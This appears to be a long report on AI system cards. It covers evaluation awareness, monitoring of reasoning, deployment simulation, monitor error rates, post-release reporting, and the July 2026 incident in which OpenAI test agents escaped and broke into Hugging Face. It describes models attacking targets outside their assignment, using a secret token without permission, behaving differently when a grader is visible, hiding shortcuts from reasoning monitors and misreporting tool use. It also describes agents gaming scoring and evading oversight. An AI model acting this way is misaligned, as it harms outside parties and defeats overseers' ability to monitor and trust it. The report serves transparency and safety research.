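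Bad results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In simulated hacking exercises by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, for example by contributing malicious code to an open-source project. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much less worrying. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. AISI is still investigating, and the card reports the question as open.

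Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a subsection on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its biology assessment, next to one of the claims that awareness could weaken. Mowshowitz describes Argon's awareness as much higher than before and finds mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. He quotes reasoning in which Argon decides against hijacking a compiler because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. A tester would count this run as good behaviour, but Argon's stated reason might not apply when it expects no researcher to be watching.

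According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment and cited the model's strong awareness of being evaluated as a reason. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that current ways of measuring this are imperfect (Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by starting some scenarios from real internal transcripts. It also keeps separate lines of argument so that its conclusions don't depend on behavioural tests alone.

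More realistic tests will help only for a while, since newer models detect inconsistencies that older ones missed. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra already reports more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed. OpenAI also says that its monitors can miss deliberate underperformance. A card should give the awareness rate for every test that supports a major safety claim, alongside the rate in real use. If awareness is so common that the test supports no conclusion, the card should say so, as Apollo did.

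### Training that affects the evidence

Testers rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, so readers need to know whether training has changed what the model writes there. If a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts and the penalty also applies to its written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

Counting only the shortcuts the model mentioned would then make it look more honest, even though a monitor that reads its reasoning would miss more shortcuts than before. To keep such monitoring useful, Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors, according to a passage from its Argon report that Mowshowitz quotes.

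A developer can state in one sentence whether it put such pressure on a model's reasoning, without revealing its training methods. OpenAI, for example, is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. Such a statement is useful because Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When asked to reason in a particular style, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra did so 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in reasoning of similar length. OpenAI doesn't yet know why, so readers should treat Astra's reasoning as weaker evidence than Sol's, even if nobody trained Astra to hide anything.

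Training can also make a model behave differently when it expects a grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on graded tasks, choosing the worst they could find. Many of the tasks were flawed in ways that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than ordinary Claude elsewhere, refusing, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do the things it had refused. An alignment test without a visible grader would have missed the problem. A developer that discovers many of its training tasks were flawed should disclose this in the card and test the model both with and without a visible grader.

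### Judgement in place of a test

Anthropic explained in February 2026 that its biology tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. When the risk has been unclear, Anthropic has applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

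Developers increasingly fill this gap with an overall judgement based on many kinds of evidence. In its report on Argon, Google concludes that AI is not significantly accelerating its AI research from end to end, though parts of the work are becoming automated. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI and Anthropic also relying more on overall judgement. He considers their decisions reasonable so far, but warns that the approach fails completely if the people in charge only want to appear safe.

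Expert judgement is the most common substitute for a test. It can also affect a test without readers noticing, when it is used to set the warning line. OpenAI published the lines for Critical biology that it based partly on its survey of 14 experts, but not the range of their answers, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, half of the experts suggested a much lower line.

A developer can also survey its own staff, who may have used the model every day for weeks. They know its weaknesses on real work better than outsiders do. However, they may own shares in the company or want the release to go ahead, and people are often bad at estimating how much time a tool saves them. A card that relies on such a survey should give the exact question, how many people received it, how many answered, and what they answered. Anonymous replies would make it easier for staff to disagree with their managers.

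Trend lines offer a third kind of evidence. If each new model has improved by about the same amount, a developer can estimate the next model's score and investigate if the actual result is far higher. This works poorly when progress is uneven. AISI's tests suggest that the length of the math problems Astra can solve without any written reasoning may have risen about tenfold, though contamination may have inflated the estimate. A forecast based on earlier models would probably not have predicted such an increase.

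Mowshowitz had the same worry about biology. He accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt is reasonable because experts who expect gradual progress may explain away the first signs of a jump.

A card should clearly separate test results from the developer's judgement. For example, the developer of an invented model, Heron 3, could write: "Heron 3 passes all our quick biology tests, so they can't settle whether it could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. We asked 12 virologists, five of them our employees, to spend two days with the helpful-only version. Seven thought that it could not, three were unsure and two thought that it could. We believe the risk is low, but we are applying the stronger safeguards because two experts disagree." Readers can't check the virologists' reasoning from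 this, but they can see how divided the experts were and how many worked for the developer.

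## Estimating behaviour in real use before release

The *prevalence* of a behaviour is the share of real conversations or tasks in which it occurs. A bank that expects to run a million conversations a month through a model needs to know the prevalence of bad answers to work out how many its staff will have to catch. Developers can estimate prevalence before release, but not from most of the tests in a system card.

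### Where the test cases come from

Testers can invent cases, pick hard ones from past traffic, or draw a representative sample of that traffic. Invented cases, such as the hacking exercise in which OpenAI tempted Astra to cheat, let testers examine dangerous but rare situations. Hard cases are more realistic because they come from real users, but testers choose them because earlier models handled them badly. Testers pick the conversations in a representative sample at random, so most are ordinary.

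Only a representative sample of conversations can show how common failures are in real use. With invented or hard cases, the failure rate depends on how many difficult situations the testers included. Suppose a model fails 18% of hard cases. If one real conversation in 100 is that hard, these failures affect 0.18% of all conversations. If only one in 10,000 is that hard, they affect 0.0018%. The overall failure rate would also include failures in ordinary conversations, which the hard cases don't cover.

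OpenAI calls its main set of hard cases Production Benchmarks. It introduced them when its models were scoring close to the maximum on its earlier tests, and built them around conversations in which existing models did not yet respond ideally. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". According to the GPT-5.5 card, the model failed 17.8% of the hard cases on harassment, but OpenAI estimated from a representative sample that about 0.056% of the model's answers in real conversations would break the harassment policy, a rate roughly 300 times lower. A card should print a warning like Astra's next to the scores, because a journalist could easily report the 17.8% as the model's normal failure rate.

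Hard cases can also mislead readers about whether a new model is better than the old one. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. It published both findings and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

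### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's method for estimating prevalence is *deployment simulation*, which means running a new model on tasks from past use. For a chatbot it works like this:

1. Testers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and testers add any they find to their list.
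4. A grading model labels each answer for every behaviour on the list, following fixed instructions.
5. Testers compare the resulting rates with those of the old model, ideally after running it on the same conversations in the same way.

The audit in step 3 gives the simulation a big advantage over a set of hard cases, which can reveal only the problems its designers thought to look for. But the simulation covers only one answer per conversation, so it doesn't show how a user would react to that answer or what the model would do next. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates.

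Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools. If testers let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could delete files or leak data. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how realistic this is by showing a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asking which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

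### The simulation of Astra's coding work

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran it and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks that employees had already given to Codex. A monitor graded the misbehaviour in each run from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

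| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Severity 3 or above | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 |

Because the counts are small, Astra's 53% reduction at severity 3 or above could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%, assuming the flags are independent. Flags for credential searches became more frequent even though the total fell. In one severity-3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Examples like this help a security team more than the percentage does because they show which permissions to restrict.

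OpenAI cautions that the study is mainly evidence about risk inside the company, because outside use differs. OpenAI's employees work on one company's code and probably know the tool well. Customers will give Astra different tasks and permissions, and some will try to misuse it. The study is reasonable evidence that Astra oversteps less often than Sol on coding work like OpenAI's, but not that the 0.063% rate would hold elsewhere. The simulation was also less realistic than the best earlier one, as the judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one less often, 42.6% of the time.

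Readers can't compare Astra's rate with GPT-5.5's either. The GPT-5.5 card reported severity 3 misbehaviour in 0.01% of runs in a similar test in April, about a sixth of Astra's rate, but that test used different tasks, and OpenAI has since increased the number of misbehaviour categories it tracks from 6 to 11. The comparison with Sol is much better evidence because Astra and Sol worked on the same tasks under the same monitor.

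For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI also used representative ChatGPT conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content and deception. GPT-5.5 seemed to present made-up facts more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms. Mowshowitz objected in *GPT 5.5* (2026) that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its test has to assume the worst until it does. That is a sensible rule for a release decision, but in the card it is enough to report the increase together with the suspected cause, as OpenAI did.

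### Comparing forecasts with later rates

A developer can check such a forecast after release by labelling real conversations in the same way. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and reconstructed forecasts for earlier models. They improved their method after GPT-5.4's release, but finalised the new forecasts before any of them looked at the results.

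The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for OpenAI's hard cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the hard cases because three of their six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not predict any change. Without those three, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard cases 7 out of 10.

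Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much further off. The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the poorer ones, in cases per 100,000 answers.

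| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

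In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before that release. But their forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The three poorer forecasts in the table all predicted that a behaviour would become less common, but it became more common, which is more dangerous than the opposite error.

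Williams and colleagues also compared simulation with the simplest possible forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so it did not beat the simple forecast overall. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation is therefore most useful as a warning of large changes. A card should give the previous model's observed rates beside the forecast so that readers can see how much the simulation adds.

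Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without these, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but they can't control what users will ask next month. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the rates from a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic differed from the observed rates by a median factor of only 1.2. This figure includes simulation errors but not changes in what people use the model for.

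Outside researchers can use the method without a company's private data, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. A developer with no users of its own could also start with public conversations.

### What a clean result allows

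The 3/*n* upper bound for a test without failures assumes *n* independent trials that each fail with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*. The table converts the bound into failures per billion conversations.

| Representative trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures per billion conversations at that rate |
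|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | about 56,000 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The second row roughly applies to Astra's severity-4 result, with coding tasks in place of conversations. Finding no severity-4 behaviour in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a rate of 1 in 18,000.

This bound assumes that the monitor catches every case. OpenAI tested an earlier monitor on real transcripts that people had graded, and reported the results in the GPT-5.5 card. The monitor recognized 97.6% of clear severity-3 cases but only 69% of borderline ones. If a monitor misses 31% of cases, the bound for 54,000 clean trials rises to about 1 in 12,400, or 81,000 per billion. There were only 21 clear transcripts, as Mowshowitz pointed out, so even the 97.6% is uncertain. The monitor also did worse on unfamiliar problems. When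 OpenAI removed a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still graded most severity-3 cases 2 or higher, but it graded fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read the cases graded 3 or 4, so they could have missed a new kind of serious misbehaviour.

OpenAI estimates that its simulations can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Testers could improve the odds by sampling risky conversations more heavily and giving those results less weight in the total. For example, they could take half the sample from chemistry conversations that make up 1% of traffic. But this would fail if a new model's abilities led people to use it in ways that don't appear in old conversations. Developers therefore still need invented test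 cases for rare but disastrous failures, such as helping with a biological weapon.

### What to state about the test

A forecast takes up little space in a card, but readers need six facts to interpret it. OpenAI's publications contain an example of each.

| Fact | What to state | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date | The product, the models that produced the traffic, and the first and last day | ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 |
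| Consent and privacy | Whose data the developer used and what it removed | Only users who allow their data to improve models; identifying details removed automatically |
| Sampling | How the developer chose the cases, how many, and which it excluded | A uniform sample, without business accounts, temporary chats or conversations with attached files |
| Tools | Whether they were real or simulated, and how realistic | Simulated for Astra; the judge took the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time |
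| Labeller's errors | The share of bad cases it misses and of good cases it flags | 97.6% of clear cases and 69% of borderline ones caught for GPT-5.5 |
| Differences from expected use | New users, tools, settings or safeguards | Employees' coding tasks, which differ from customers' |

What a forecast excludes can matter as much as its result. A law firm that uses ChatGPT Enterprise to analyse attached contracts would learn little from a forecast that excludes business accounts and attachments. OpenAI's forecasts of disallowed content cover only the model, and the company expects users to see fewer violations once its other protections are in place.

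The card should also specify the unit for each forecast rate, such as answers or conversations. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's answers would violate its harassment policy. That is 86,000 in a billion answers, but the number per billion conversations would be higher because most conversations probably contain several answers.

Finally, the developer should keep a working copy of the whole test, including the grader's instructions. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened later because it had changed its simulation too much. It said in the GPT-5.6 card that it would prioritise such checks for future cards.

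## Reporting what happens after release

A developer can check its forecasts only once people are using the model. The system card, published at release, should therefore explain how the developer will collect results from general use, and later reports should give the findings.

| Subject | In the card on release day | In later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour by the model | What the monitor looks for, how, and in which products | How often it occurred, by severity |
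| Misuse by people | What leads to a block, a review or a ban | Attempts found, how many succeeded, what the developer did |
| Safeguards | Known gaps in coverage | Failures, how long they lasted, changes made |
| Incidents | Who can stop the model, and how quickly they must act | What happened, who suffered harm, how long detection took |
| Data | What the developer keeps, and for how long | How much use the results leave out |
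| Publication | When the first results will appear | The results, and any change in method |

### What the card can announce

The Astra card includes most of what belongs in the middle column for one kind of monitoring, the search for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI applies this monitoring wherever Astra uses tools in Codex, ChatGPT or the Responses API. The monitor checks for actions outside the user's instructions, such as moving sensitive data without permission. It runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so some harm can happen before it intervenes. In some products, users can read why the agent was paused and decide whether to resume. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

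Some customers have an agreement that OpenAI will not retain their data. OpenAI's monitoring complies with these agreements, so the company can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

A card should state how long the developer keeps ordinary and flagged conversations, because this limits what it can investigate later. In July 2026, OpenAI began investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. The earliest sign it found dated from 68 days before the investigation began. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have lost the first five weeks of evidence. Those records came from internal tests, so keeping them didn't put customers' privacy at risk. For customers' conversations, a developer has to weigh that risk against the value of old evidence.

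The developer of Heron 3, an invented model, could cover most of this in a few sentences: "We monitor every task in which Heron 3 uses tools. We keep flagged conversations for 180 days and others for 30. Our results will leave out tasks from customers who forbid us to store data, which make up about a fifth of all tasks. A severe alert pauses the task, and a staff member reviews it within an hour. We will publish the first results by 15 March."

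### The measures and their denominators

A count of bad events means little without a denominator, the total they were drawn from. For most measures, developers can choose among several denominators, and the choice can greatly change the result.

| Measure | What to count | What to divide it by |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of harmful or deceptive behaviour | Conversations with a confirmed case | All conversations in the monitored products |
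| Successful jailbreaks | Attacks that got useful forbidden help past every safeguard | Known attempts |
| False blocks | Harmless requests that the safeguards stopped | All harmless requests |
| Account bans | Accounts closed, by reason | Active accounts |
| Time to detect and respond | Hours from the first harmful action to an alert, and from the alert to a stop | No division; give the median and the longest time |
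| Patterns of use | Conversations about each kind of task | All conversations in the sample |

A report should give prevalence both per conversation and per person, because the two rates can differ. If 100 conversations in a million contain a deceptive answer, the rate per conversation is 1 in 10,000. But if those million conversations came from 100,000 people, and each deceptive answer reached a different person, 1 person in 1,000 received one. User complaints are a poor substitute for monitoring here because people may not recognise that a model has manipulated them, as Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*.

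**Successful jailbreaks** are hard to count because the best ones may look like ordinary use. A developer that finds 1,000 attempts, 10 of them successful, would report a success rate of 1%. If it missed another 40 successful attempts, the real rate is almost 5%. The developer also needs a rule for what counts as success. When four outside companies attacked Astra's safeguards before release, OpenAI assessed how much forbidden content a jailbreak opened up and then how much it weakened the model's abilities. The companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. If OpenAI applied the same criteria to attacks it discovers after release, readers could see how well that result held up.

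For **false blocks**, a developer can report the share of harmless requests that it blocked or the share of blocks that were mistaken. These figures can differ widely. When dangerous requests are rare, a classifier that blocks only 5% of harmless requests may still be wrong nearly every time it blocks something. A biologist deciding whether to buy access needs the first figure, preferably for biology requests alone. The number of appeals will understate false blocks, since many people rephrase a blocked request or give up.

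**Account bans** depend on the developer's effort as much as on users' behaviour, so a rise could mean more abuse, better detection or stricter rules. Bans are also only one of several penalties. OpenAI may instead monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests or restrict its access to advanced biology and hacking abilities. Since November 2026, ChatGPT has also suspended users for 24 hours when it flags an attempt to find or generate child sexual abuse material. A report should list each penalty separately and give how many bans the developer reversed.

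The unit being counted also matters. In its child-safety report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says that it may send the authorities several reports about one user or one piece of content, and that the total includes follow-up reports. The total is therefore not a count of offenders.

Figures for **time to detect and respond** should include incidents that outsiders discovered. Leaving them out would hide the developer's worst detection failures and make the median look better.

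**Patterns of use** help explain changes in the other measures. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of coding tasks and 0.01% of other conversations. If coding grows from 10% to 40% of use, the overall rate rises from 0.019% to 0.046%, even though the rate for each kind of use stays the same. If the developer published only the overall rate, the model would seem to be getting worse.

### Why raw flag counts mislead

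Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model, and it deceives the user in 1,000 of them, or 1 in 10,000. A monitor that catches 80% of these cases will flag 800. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 conversations, it adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 7.4% of the roughly 10,800 flags are then real, and dividing flags by conversations would give a deception rate almost eleven times the true rate.

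Changes in the number of flags can also mislead. The table shows what happens to the same 10 million conversations when the model or the monitor changes.

| Situation | Real cases | Flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and monitor | 1,000 | 10,800 | 7.4% |
| Model deceives half as often | 500 | 10,400 | 3.8% |
| Monitor raises half as many false alarms | 1,000 | 5,800 | 13.8% |
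| Monitor catches 40% of real cases instead of 80% | 1,000 | 10,400 | 3.8% |

Halving the deception reduces the flags by only 4%, while a more precise monitor reduces them by 46% without any improvement in the model.

Human review corrects for the false alarms. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flags, they should find about 74 real cases. Allowing for chance, between 5.9% and 9.2% of all flags are real, or roughly 640 to 990 conversations. The developer then divides this range by the share of real cases that the monitor catches. If that share is 80%, the estimate is 800 to 1,240 real cases, a range that includes the true number. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 2% of the harmless flags as real, they will count about 92 cases instead of 74, so it is worth having two people read each conversation and reporting how often they disagree.

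Reviewing flags doesn't show what the monitor missed. In the table, a model that deceives half as often and a monitor that catches half as much produce the same number of flags and the same share that are real deception, so a developer could mistake a failing monitor for a less deceptive model. This is a practical concern for Astra, whose written reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

The original monitor misses 200 cases among almost 10 million conversations, or 1 in 50,000. Reviewers sampling the unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 150,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one missed case. As with simulated traffic, they can improve the odds by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily. Developers can also plant known cases and count how many the monitor catches, although planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

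Flags need careful checking. According to OpenAI's Astra card, every flag at severity 4, the highest level, has so far been a false alarm or part of an artificial test of the monitor.

An earlier disclosure covered five months of monitoring OpenAI's internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of tasks and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing it. The alert rate therefore overstates how often such behaviour, where the monitor could detect it, arose in ordinary work. OpenAI added that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since subtle misbehaviour could escape both employees and the monitor.

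### What developers have published

Some of the earliest figures from real use appeared in the card OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had already tried the model on a share of ChatGPT users and compared its answers with GPT-4o's. Sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, according to the passage of the *GPT-5 System Card* quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score had fallen from 0.145 to 0.052, or 64%, so the test came close to predicting the change in real use. But relative changes don't show how common sycophancy was. A fall of 75% could be from 4% of answers to 1%, or from 0.04% to 0.01%, and a parent or a psychiatrist would judge those very differently.

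OpenAI also added to the card after release. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in mental or emotional distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Just over three weeks later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that, with the update, 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of the desired behaviour. The original card had told readers that work in this area was continuing.

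The most detailed recent example concerns a much narrower model, a classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 to detect child sexual abuse material in images, including previously uncatalogued ones. Its model card has a section on evaluation with real traffic. When people reviewed images that the classifier had flagged in actual use, they confirmed 72% as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, adds that the classifier could reduce the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as OpenAI's existing system. Those two results are consistent with OpenAI's claim that a flagged image is about twice as likely to be abusive as before, since finding the same number of abusive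 images among 52% as many flags nearly doubles their share.

None of these figures shows how many abusive images the classifier misses. The card does give test-set results on this, which differ sharply by race. The main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praise OpenAI for revealing the gap and expect it to investigate the cause. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, led the original proposal for model cards, which was meant to expose this kind of difference. Other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better.

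Anthropic has published more about what people use its models for. Its Clio system has Claude summarize conversations and group them by topic, so analysts can study the groups without reading individual chats. The company's Economic Index uses this kind of data to study work. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, consider Anthropic's reporting an early example for others to build on. The reporting is a good source for patterns of use, but a count of coding conversations doesn't show how often the code was harmful or wrong.

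Anthropic's threat reports are closer to a record of misuse. The August 2025 report described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. Security teams can learn from such a case what an attack looks like, but not how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chooses which cases to publish and can describe only the ones it found.

Google's nearest equivalent may be its transparency reports, some voluntary and some required by EU law. Pratt and Tanjaya list them as an example of reporting policy violations. The reports are a useful template for counting removals and penalties, but they cover Google's services in general. A customer who wants to know how often Gemini misleads its users needs a measurement of the model itself.

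### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts, which together show how companies can disclose an incident before anyone understands what happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet |
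| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
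| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out before the company knew whose agents were responsible. It reported that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with public models but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. A first notice doesn't need to contain much more. Customers could take precautions at once, and a more technical account followed on 29 July.

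OpenAI's detection time depends on which event it is measured from. The alert on 19 July came eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. It came 22 days after the earlier alert that staff had decided did not justify stopping the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, and almost eight weeks after a team first noticed the message board. OpenAI could also have truthfully reported that it went public one day after identifying the cause. It published enough dates for readers to calculate all four intervals, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

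The incident also exposes a weakness in the reassuring results from OpenAI's internal coding agents. Before July, the company was monitoring the written reasoning of most of those agents, but not of the agents in these tests. Readers could not use a clean record in monitored work to judge what happened in unmonitored work. Reports should therefore state what share of all activity, including internal activity, the monitor covers.

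OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but a monitor tested on a past incident has an advantage if its designers already know what to look for. OpenAI did use hindsight to improve the monitor it investigated the case with. The new rule for responders requires them to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will be easier to check, since a later report could state how often they met that limit.

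OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the investigators identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

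They also corrected news reports that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a hacking test. The agents already had a way to produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's account adds that the effort was pointless, since its own version of the scoring program never checked how an agent had obtained an answer. As a safeguard, hiding the answers more carefully would not have addressed the agents' main reason for the attack.

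Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state near the top of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they examined the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Two sentences like these show readers how far they can rely on an outside investigation.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI's technical report leaves out the exact instructions the agents received. This is a significant gap, because AISI's simulated hacking exercises with Astra showed that instructions can strongly affect whether an agent stays within its assignment. OpenAI could probably publish the instructions without helping an attacker much.

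An incident like this needs its own report, linked from the system card of every released model involved. The model that led the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, so it had no card. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The Astra card refers readers to the incident report and explains which controls and tests OpenAI introduced afterwards.

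### Proposals for regular reports

Incident reports appear only when something has gone badly wrong. Chan, a researcher at GovAI, proposes that developers also report regularly on whether their models behave as promised. Some developers publish a *model spec*, a document that describes how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the two main examples. Under Chan's proposal, the system card would give a test result for every behaviour in the spec, or explain why there is none. After release, the developer would publish results from real use in separate reports, in updates to the card or on a continuously updated web page.

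Developers would also keep a public collection of serious violations. For each one, they would describe what happened, how severe it was, how they investigated and resolved it, and what they changed to prevent another. Chan also wants them to explain their procedures, including who is responsible for adherence and which results would lead them to withdraw a model. He cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after somebody changed its standing instructions without authorization. A version of xAI's risk framework published the following month still described no measures against such changes.

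The main attraction of this proposal is that the developer commits to a list of behaviours before it knows the results, so it can't report only the measures on which the model improved. But as Chan acknowledges, the same commitment could tempt developers to write vaguer specs or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve. Archiving old specs and continuing to report on any behaviour that a developer removes would make this easier to spot.

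Chan also doubts that a score such as 95% adherence would mean much by itself. A 5% failure rate is annoying if the model is overconfident in those cases, but disastrous if it produces sexual content about children. Developers should therefore report each behaviour separately and give examples of the violations they counted.

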